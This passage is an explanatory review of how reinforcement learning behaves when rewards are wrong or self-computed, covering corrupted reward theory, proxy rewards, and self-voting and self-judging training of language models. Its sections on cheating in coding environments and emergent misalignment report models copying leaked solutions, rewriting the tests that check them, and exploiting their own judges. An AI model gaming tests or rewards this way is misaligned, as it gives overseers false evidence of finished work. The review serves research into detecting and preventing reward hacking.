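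Most other remedies keep the penalties but make them smaller where they could do harm. *VESPO* (2026) reduces the penalty on answers that the model has already become less likely to give. Penalties can also overwhelm the rewards when an older version of the model wrote the answers and the current model is very unlikely to give them, so *ASymPO* (2026) rescales each answer's contribution. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) reports that when the probabilities used to generate answers differed from those of the model in training, balancing rewards and penalties only delayed a runaway increase in randomness. Correcting the drift at every step prevented it in runs of 100 steps.

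Sometimes designers penalise the wrong thing. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes attempts to shorten models' reasoning by penalising length in wrong answers as well as correct ones. A model can reduce that penalty by giving shorter wrong answers, and in these runs both the reasoning and the accuracy collapsed. Applying the length penalty only to correct answers removed the main cause, but one such run still collapsed.

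### Does a penalised tendency disappear?

A penalty can make an answer extremely rare, but it can't reduce the probability to zero, because the exponential of a logit is always positive. Penalties also become rare before the behaviour is gone. If a model behaves badly once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts will contain an example to penalise, but after release the model would still behave badly about 100 times in a million conversations. Zhu and colleagues consider it a strength that penalties stop when the mistakes do, since this prevents overfitting. When the behaviour is dangerous, though, this is a weakness similar to the hot stove effect.

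Several results above suggest that penalties often change what a model says more than what it can say. In Decugis and colleagues' failure-weighted runs, up to 90% of the change in the 7-billion-parameter model was in its output layer, which turns the results of its internal processing into next-token scores. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferred refusals was enough to make harmful responses common, so the model could evidently still write the responses it had been refusing to give.

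However, the effects of a penalty extend beyond the questions used in training. NOPO's improvements carried over to unfamiliar programming problems, and in Razin and colleagues' experiments a penalty on one word changed the probability of others. As with the two tones, how far the effects spread depends on what the model represents as similar. A model penalised for lying about its code might become more honest in general, or only more careful in its statements about code.

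This evidence is indirect, because most of these experiments measured correct answers in mathematics, programming and search rather than tendencies such as dishonesty. A direct test would be to penalise a behaviour in some situations until it almost disappears, then look for it in situations the training never covered. Researchers could also measure how much new training it takes to bring the behaviour back.

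## What can feedback correct when the reward signal is wrong?

In the programming experiments above, many wrong programs passed the public tests. More training on the same tests can't fix this because the error is in the reward, and a learner that estimates the reward more accurately also learns its errors.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads 1, the highest possible reward. Suppose that standing in the shower is really worth 0, and that the robot starts with this correct value. Suppose also that it wrongly values the hallway at 1, where the sensor works and reads 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no later rewards, the two values change like this:

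| Visits | Hallway (wrong value, right reward) | Shower (right value, wrong reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 28 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The robot never gets negative feedback about the shower. Every TD error there is positive, and the errors shrink as the learned value moves away from the correct one, so a designer who watched only the errors would think learning was going well.

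Random faults do much less harm. If the sensor read too high as often as too low, the errors would cancel out over many visits. The shower's fault always skews the reading in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward by exploiting the difference between the proxy and the true reward. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The boat lost every race because it circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets.

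### Two worlds with the same readings

Even a cleverer robot can't work out that its sensor is faulty if any pattern of faults is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove this using regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best policy for its environment would. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot can spend each of 100 steps either in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or baking cakes in the kitchen, where it reads 0. In one possible world the sensor is right. In the mirror-image world, baking is worth 1 and showering is worth 0, but the sensor gives the same readings, so it is wrong in both rooms. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends x steps in the shower, its regret is 100 − x in the first world and x in the mirror world. Its regret is therefore at least 50 in one of the worlds, out of a maximum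 of 100.

The general proof has the same structure. Let M and m be the largest and smallest amounts of true reward that any policy could earn in t steps, and let G be what the robot's policy earns. Its regret is M − G. In the mirror world, every policy earns t minus what it earned before, so the best policy earns t − m and the robot's regret is:

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The robot's two regrets add up to M − m. Everitt and colleagues pick the world in which M − m is largest, so it equals the greatest regret any policy could have in any world. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of that maximum. This gives what they call a No Free Lunch theorem, which states that if every true reward and every corruption is possible, no policy's worst-case regret is below half the maximum.

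They don't find this surprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the readings and the truth. Still, the theorem shows that more experience can't solve the problem by itself, because the two worlds always produce the same experience. In the example, a robot that chooses each step by coin toss achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret.

### Treating the reward as evidence

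A natural response is to design an agent that uses the sensor's reading as evidence about the true reward instead of trying to maximise the reading. Everitt and colleagues test this idea, making the task much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are common. They compare a Bayesian agent that maximises expected observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward.

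For some sets of possible worlds, both agents do almost as badly as possible. Their long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with 100 such states they lose 0.99 of a possible 1. The agent designed to maximize true reward visits every state, then settles in the one it estimates to be best. But the set also contains a world with the same readings in which that state is worth almost nothing and another is worth 1, and the agent cannot tell from its observations which world it is in.

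This result is also about the worst case. An agent that maximises expected true reward does as well as possible on average if its initial beliefs about faults are right. But the result shows that trying to maximise true reward doesn't make up for a lack of information about where the faults are.

### A second opinion

An ordinary agent observes the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so if the reward signal is wrong there, the agent gets no evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about the reward in one place while they are in another. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether it should spend its day in the shower.

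Suppose there are two states and the agent knows that at most one of them distorts what it observes. In each state, it receives a report on both, and both reports give the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. The reports must be right, because they could only be wrong if both states distorted them. An ordinary learner sees only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

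More generally, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory. Observing each reward from more than 2q states also works, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states, because most of the reports must then be accurate. If at most two states are corrupt, five reports are enough. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every report. The bound on how long this takes grows exponentially with the distance between states, so the proof shows that learning is possible but doesn't provide a practical method.

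Stories about what people value and careful human evaluations in the laboratory could both supply such reports. An agent can hear a story about the shower almost anywhere. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because the agent mostly learns about places it could reach next and may misread the person's actions in the place it needs to check.

All this assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. If everybody the robot consults has the same mistaken idea about showers, they will all give the same wrong report. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling human misjudgements probably requires different assumptions.

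### Settling for a good reading

An agent with no other source of information about the reward can still avoid choosing the state with the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

Suppose that one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and the threshold is 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assume that at least half the states are worth ½ or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on, which means that at least 32 states pass. A random choice among them is sound about 97% of the time, so the agent earns at least 0.94 per step on average. With the best threshold, the long-run regret per step is at most:

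1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

N is the number of states, and q is the number of corrupt states. The bound is 0.06 when one state in 1,000 is corrupt and 0.75 when one in four is.

In a small simulated grid, one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 each. After a million steps, Q-learning was stuck on the corrupt tile, with an average true reward of 0.009. Quantilisation with a threshold of 0.8 averaged about 0.77. With only one goal tile, it averaged 0.05 at that threshold and 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2. Quantilisation's random choice offers less protection when there are fewer good options for each corrupt one. Ordinary random exploration helped little even with four goal tiles, because the agent kept returning to the tile with the highest observed reward.

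Quantilisation also leaves the false value in place and only makes the agent less likely to act on it. The simple version requires the agent to visit every state and be able to stay in it. Another version drops the second requirement, but Everitt and colleagues describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### When a step towards the goal earns a reward

The fault in the shower is accidental, but a common way of teaching agents what people want can systematically produce a similar one. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a proxy rewards a step that is useful only because of what it leads to.

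The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the true reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the means state, which has a reward of −1. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal state, which has a large reward M. It always returns to the common state from the goal.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and the agent earns 20 − 1 = 19. That is about 0.19 per step, the best the agent can do.

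Suppose the proxy gives +1 for the means, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, and is correct everywhere else. An agent earns 21 points of proxy reward in a full cycle of 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but earns 1 per step by staying at the means. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there for ever and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the means has the same effect.

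More experience won't help this agent. Its estimate that staying earns 1 per step is correct, and it receives no sign of the −1.

### How preferences turn value into reward

Designers often learn a reward from people's choices instead of writing it themselves. People watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The usual method then looks for rewards that make those choices likely, assuming that:

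P(A chosen over B) = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

The logistic function σ (sigma) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A sensible person also considers what will happen after a clip ends, so they may prefer a clip that ends with the agent about to reach the goal, even though nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the final state to each clip's total.

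If every clip shows a single step and both clips start in the same state, the starting reward cancels out. The person then compares the values of the two end states, but the method treats the result as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if enough comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

In the example, being at the means instead of the common state saves 100 steps of waiting. An average step is worth 0.186 to an agent that behaves well, so the value of the means is about 18.6 higher than that of the common state.

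| State | True reward | Reward learned from choices |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 |

People made no mistake in these choices, but the method still turned a small penalty into a reward almost as large as the goal's. An agent trained on the learned reward gets 18.6 per step for staying at the means and about 0.38 per step for completing the cycle. The same thing happens at ε = 0.01 for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which is less extreme but can have the same result if the goal is valuable enough and rare enough.

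In a 2018 experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent using rewards learned from people had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a useful early step, and a cured patient leaves therapy. A therapist rewarded for that step might repeat it indefinitely and never move on to longer periods.

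The proof that single-step comparisons turn value into reward applies to any Markov decision process, but the proofs that the agent then does as badly as possible cover only the three-state example. The proof for slight mixtures of reward and value also relies on a precise definition, which Marklund and colleagues doubt real learned rewards will fit. They expect problems in tasks where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in, but many tasks don't have both properties.

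In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to reward progress without changing which policies are best. The agent gains points for moving to a more promising state and loses them for moving back, so without discounting it gains nothing by staying in place or going in circles. This is difficult to apply to learned rewards because nobody has separated the bonus for progress from the reward for the goal.

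### What happened when agents got better

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of how agents behave when trained on flawed rewards. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, managing an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. With five of the proxies, agents earned less true reward as they became more capable, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

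In one traffic task, the true aim included short journeys, but the agents were rewarded for average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway could move faster, but the stopped car made no progress. Tests on the small networks alone would have given little warning of this behaviour.

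The other four proxies caused no such drop. In *Riverraid*, for example, a proxy for surviving without shooting mostly raised the game score as well. A flawed reward is harmful only if the agent can find a behaviour that scores differently under the proxy and the true reward, and a more capable agent can find more such behaviours.

Language models can show the same gap without any training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned simple grid games into text. The models saw one reward, while a hidden score measured what the researchers wanted. In one game, models took a shortcut through a dangerous area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

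Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The reward went up, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Finer credit assignment, prompts to explore and more randomness did not solve the problem, which makes sense because none of them adds information about the hidden score.

Some of these failures have more than one cause. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single rewarded tile and earned a visible reward of 9.4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps, so the loop was a poor choice even under the flawed reward. Good scores can also be misleading. The same Qwen model scored well on a test of whether agents let somebody interrupt them, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

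### Cheating in coding environments

Coding tasks give a language model many ways to pass a test without solving the problem. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models copied solutions from leftover files and from the code's change history. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of tasks but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the copying.

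A hack can also fade and come back. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that could rewrite the tests meant to check their code. At first their attempts failed, and they went back to solving the problems. Later they found a way that worked, and the cheating returned. Negative feedback from this reward could reduce the cheating only while it earned nothing.

The most direct remedy is to repair the reward. *Maco-RL* removed the leaks it had found and protected the test files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate agent to search its coding environments for exploits, closed those the agent found, and repeated the search until no more turned up. This method closes only the exploits that the agent can find.

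Changing the weights of a flawed reward may not fix it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward that added points for good habits to points for correct answers. The model learned to collect the habit points, and the total reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the weights only moved the problem elsewhere. The proposed fix is to reward habits only when the answer is correct, so that the model can no longer make up for wrong answers with good habits.

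Rewards that come from another neural network are harder to repair. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an attempt to retrain such a network to fix the faults that a model had exploited. The retrained network was about as accurate as the original on test data, but the model hacked it too, mostly in new ways. The model's quality on a separate test rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

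Repairs have gone better in smaller tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to learn a correction to flawed rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. New agents trained from scratch on the repaired rewards did almost as well as possible. The paper advises against training a new agent for longer than the agents used during the repair were trained, since it might find faults that never came up during the repair.

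### Can later training undo the damage?

An agent may already have learned to cheat by the time someone repairs its reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several remedies in a model that had learned to hack its reward from its training examples. Penalizing detected hacks let the true reward recover and keep improving. Removing every hacking example before reinforcement learning began kept hacking near zero throughout, with a true reward of about 0.78. All the remedies required some access to the true reward or to labels showing which attempts were hacks, like the second opinions in Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

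Removing only some of the bad examples may achieve nothing. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model trained on 605 examples of hacking scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking on new tasks, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Leaving out 151 of the examples made no difference, presumably because the remaining 454 trained the same behavior.

Penalising a visible sign of reward hacking can remove the sign without stopping the hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that random errors in a check do less harm than systematic ones.

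Another approach changes what the model learns from a hack. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model to exploit the loophole during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. They hope the model will learn to cheat when asked rather than in general. In *Countdown-Code*, this nearly eliminated hacking once the instruction was removed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found only partial and inconsistent benefits on coding tasks, where a model without any safeguard hacked in up to 49.8% of its responses.

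Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that models that learn to hack rewards can become misaligned in ways that extend beyond coding, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They also note that some earlier experiments, including that one, had primed the models to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failed attempt to prevent the effect by first training models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

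Corrective training can seem to succeed while leaving part of the problem unfixed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 10,000 further examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It then gave no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number when the prompt described a coding setting. Other coding-related prompts had similar effects, and tests on GPT-4o gave similar results. The correction worked in situations like the new examples, but much less well in the kind of setting associated with the original problem.

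### Stop learning from the reward, or carry on?

If a flawed reward would make an agent's values worse, designers could stop updating the values before this happens. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that doing this with a future AGI that learns its desires from reward would replace one danger with another.

If an AGI's desires keep changing to fit the reward, they also fit the reward's errors. For example, an AGI rewarded for human approval might learn to force people to approve. If its desires stop changing early, they depend on whatever it happened to experience first, and it may apply them badly in new situations.

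The shower robot's designers face a simple version of this choice. If they set its learning rate to 0 before it enters the shower, it can't learn to overrate the shower, but it also can't correct its overestimate of the hallway's value or learn that somebody has moved the dirty dishes.

Choosing when to stop training is hard. In machine learning, designers often stop early because a network tends to learn the general pattern before it memorises the noise. Byrnes doubts that this applies to learned values. An AI might well learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", since being caught has immediate consequences, and then there would be no early period with good values to preserve.

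Byrnes sees more promise in stopping only some updates. People learn compassion partly from others who are physically present, but most don't unlearn it by getting away with harming someone who is absent. Byrnes suggests that a part of the brain learns to recognise when other people are involved, and that its learning rate is zero unless the senses confirm that someone is there. Stopping updates can also preserve errors. If just thinking of a spider triggers fear, the fear may survive thousands of encounters with harmless spiders.

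Byrnes thinks the most serious problem with frozen desires is that their meaning can shift. Designers might make an AGI want "human flourishing" and then protect that desire from change, but a new technology may fit some associations of the phrase and not others. A person who is unsure can think about the case and notice how it feels. An AGI without human social instincts would have nothing similar to consult, and might extend the idea in a way that people would find obviously wrong.

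One reader replied that language models can already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases, and that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct. Byrnes agrees that current language models are basically fine in this respect, but credits this mainly to their imitation of human writing and expects reinforcement learning to matter more over time. Another reader proposed raising an AI gradually, as people raise children, instead of relying on a perfect reward. Byrnes accepts that experience matters but thinks no upbringing could make up for a sufficiently bad reward. A third objection is that the terms "too much" and "too little" misleadingly suggest a safe amount in between, because an agent could exploit some errors in its reward while misapplying other values.

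### Does an agent come to want reward?

The worry about too much updating is strongest if a trained agent ends up wanting reward for its own sake. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues that this usually doesn't happen. Reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action, which may not include any thought about reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has just been processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot learns that the button causes the updates. If the robot pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but the rubbish would stay on the floor. Its goal is to put rubbish in bins, so it has no reason to press the button. Some theorems guarantee that a learner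 will find the policy with the most reward, but they require it to keep trying every action, which no real robot could survive.

Critics reply that training favours whatever earns the most reward. If something other than completing the task ever earns more reward during training, an agent that aims for reward will outperform one that aims to complete the task, and training will strengthen the aim of getting reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object, training won't favour an agent that wants reward over one that wants red objects. Turner has since acknowledged that a language model may already have ideas about reward from the text it was trained on, and that reinforcement learning could strengthen them.

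The coding results don't settle whether models care about reward itself. In the *Maco-RL* run, reward often diverged from honest work, and training reinforced copying. But a model could learn to look for leaked solutions without caring about reward. A better test would let an agent choose between finishing the task without a reward and getting the reward without finishing the task.

The two views differ most about faults that the agent knows of but hasn't yet exploited. If the household robot's goal is reward, it will enter the shower once it learns that doing so short-circuits its sensor, whereas if its goal is a clean house, it has a reason to stay out. In either case, once it has gone in and received the reward, the next update makes it more likely to go back.

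## Can a learner correct itself with a reward it computes itself?

Verified answers can expose a model's mistakes, as an outside report could have exposed the faulty sensor in the shower, but they are expensive to collect, and for some problems nobody has them. Researchers have tried letting a language model score its own answers and then training it on those scores. The score may depend on whether most of the model's other answers agree with the answer, how confident the model was while writing it, or whether the model judges it correct when asked to check it. In most of these experiments, the score replaces the usual reward in GRPO.

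### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward agreement. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each attempt then receives:

r = 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

The update uses 32 of the 64 attempts, and the updated model votes afresh when the question comes up again. Since the method needs no correct answers, it can train on the test questions themselves. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly before and after training (GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions):

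| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from its own votes as from the correct answers. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points for the same method across seven models and five benchmarks.

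To see what the votes do to a single question, suppose that a share p of the model's attempts give the most common answer. If training ran until it had fully adapted to the present vote, the new share would be:

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

β sets how strongly the training objective discourages the model from moving away from its current policy. Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the right answer's share changes like this:

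| Rounds | 60% right at first | 40% right, 60% agree on one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Each real update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. In the right-hand column, the correct answer never earns a reward because the wrong attempts agree. If they had been spread over six different answers with 10% each, the correct answer would have won. A systematic mistake, such as misreading the question, makes wrong attempts agree.

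*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that taking more samples makes a majority vote more consistent but can't correct it when the most common answer is wrong. If 60% of attempts are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, a vote of eight picks the wrong answer about 29% of the time (splitting ties evenly), and a vote of 64 about 5% of the time. If 60% agree on the wrong answer and the rest are right, a vote of eight picks the right answer about 29% of the time and a vote of 64 only about 5%, so the larger vote is more likely to be wrong.

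*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote also throws away information, because it treats every losing answer alike. Mehrish and Vascon instead compare the attempts with one another and take the model's confidence into account. A correct minority can then win if it passes a threshold, which is lower when confidence predicts correctness well. Their method gained 21.7 points on average, only slightly more than plain voting, but its lead reached 7.5 points where the attempts disagreed.

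Weak models can receive mostly correct rewards even when their votes pick the wrong answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's votes initially matched the true answer on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Its wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the answer with the most votes and correctly received 0. However, the update can still favour a wrong answer. If ten attempts are all wrong and only two agree, eight of the ten rewards are correct, but the two that agree have an advantage of +0.8 and the others −0.2.

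### Does the model learn anything new?

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that the most common answer's share approaches 100% if every update raises that share and the answer stays the most common. They extend the argument to rewards for confidence, and conclude that all these methods strengthen the model's existing preferences instead of adding new knowledge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain.

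However, training can make a model more accurate than its original majority vote. After training on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored over 20 points higher on an average attempt than the original model did by majority vote. That would be impossible if the model had settled on its first majority answer to every question.

This is probably because the questions share parameters, as the high and low tones did in an earlier section. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, yet its answers to two problems outside the training went from wrong to right. Sharpening can therefore reinforce an error on one question while bringing out a useful habit on another.

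Some of the gain may have little to do with better mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens. Training cut that average to 624 and raised accuracy on them to 71.2%, while accuracy on the hardest problems rose only to 39.2%. The model could apparently solve many of the easy problems before training, but its answers were long and unclear.

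### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards an answer for the model's confidence in each token. For an answer o with |o| tokens and a vocabulary of |V| possible tokens, the reward is:

r(o) = −(1 / (|o| |V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| pᵢ(j))

Here pᵢ(j) is the probability the model gives to token j at position i. The score is 0 if every token is equally likely, and rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Intuitor samples seven answers to a problem, scores each and uses the scores as rewards in a GRPO update.

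Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5%. Intuitor may have done better on programming because it rewards the whole solution instead of only the final answer, which encourages the model to explain its steps.

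The model that computes the score also has to change during training. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence, the trained model learned to exploit it after about 100 updates. It raised its average confidence by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Answers suddenly became longer and accuracy collapsed. The exploit didn't appear when the scoring model changed along with the trained model.

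Other measures of confidence fail in different ways. If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, the model learns to write short answers, because an answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of 0.35, while one of a hundred such tokens has a probability of 0.00003. In He and colleagues' runs, rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetitive text, since a model can easily predict words it has just written.

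### When training collapses

He et al. compared five rewards that the model computes itself, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with majority voting at first worked as well as training on correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy declined most slowly with majority voting and with the confidence score used by Intuitor, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, even with the most stable settings they found.

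Over 600 steps, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. It stayed stable even on 32 problems for which almost every initial vote was wrong, and the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. With so few problems, the model can memorise particular answers without changing much else, which may be why the method has worked well on small test sets.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to the part of the updates that different problems share. Removing this part prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The risk of collapse grew with the number of problems and the model's initial uncertainty. Models that started out confident never collapsed, even in much longer runs.

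That last result suggests that He and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable. In their experiments, the rewards for Llama-3.1-8B were almost all wrong by step 40, and those for Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. But for a version of the Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. The researchers use the time to collapse as a test. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers.

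*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) addresses the same pattern of early gains and later decline by using confidence more selectively. Its method compares answers at several levels of certainty and excludes some answers, or whole groups of them, from the updates.

### Letting the model judge its own answers

Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which doesn't suit a request such as "write three bullet points about Paris without the word 'travel'". Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, turn such a request into a checklist. For each item, the model answers "yes" or "no" several times, and the item passes if enough of the answers are "yes". In the simplest version, the reward is:

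r = number of items passed / number of items

An answer about Paris that meets two of the three requirements earns ⅔. The training loop samples several answers, has the model judge each one against the checklist, and updates the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because the same parameters write and judge the answers, the model can raise its reward either by writing better answers or by judging "yes" more often. Dash and colleagues call the second outcome "always-yes collapse". Once every answer passes, all of them earn the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from.

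They trained Command R7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions:

| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model itself | 400 | 55.1 |
| A frozen copy of the original model | 200 | 73.8 |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0 |
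| A program that checks the rules | 500 | 88.9 |

The safeguards included training the model as a judge on examples with verified labels. It also learned from its own recent answers when its verdicts were clear enough, and a penalty discouraged "yes" votes on answers that had failed. The models ran for different numbers of steps, so the table isn't an exact ranking, but GPT-OSS-20B had already reached 82.4 by step 200.

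Even a frozen judge doesn't help if it has no more knowledge than the model it is judging. The separate judges were independent and better at following instructions, so the experiment can't show which of these two qualities mattered more. DeepSeek-R1, another strong model, had written the checklists. When the original Command R7B wrote them instead, training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge reached only 75.1 by step 200.

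### Is checking easier than answering?

The main hope for self-judgement is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 76 from 3, 7, 8 and 25 takes some searching, but it is easy to check that 25 × 3 + 8 − 7 = 76.

A model can correct itself without new facts. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a mathematics problem with a unique answer already determines that answer, though the model must still be able to extract it. Checking an answer gives the model a different and sometimes easier calculation. But if the model checks a date of birth from memory and remembers the wrong date, it will probably approve that wrong date.

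Whether a judge helps depends on how often it approves right and wrong answers. Suppose again that 40% of attempts are right and 60% give the same wrong answer:

| | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Average advantage of right answers | Average advantage of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful judge | 90% | 30% | +0.36 | −0.24 |
| Judge that shares the mistake | 50% | 80% | −0.18 | +0.12 |

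A useful judge can favor a correct answer that is in the minority, which a majority vote can't do. The judge doesn't have to be very accurate. GPT-OSS-20B produced a large gain even though it approved 87% of the checklist items that an answer had met and 28% of those it hadn't.

But a judge that works well on average can still reward one kind of error. If it approves 90% of right answers but always approves a certain kind of wrong one, continued training will favour that kind. The judge therefore has to stay reliable as the model's answers change during training.

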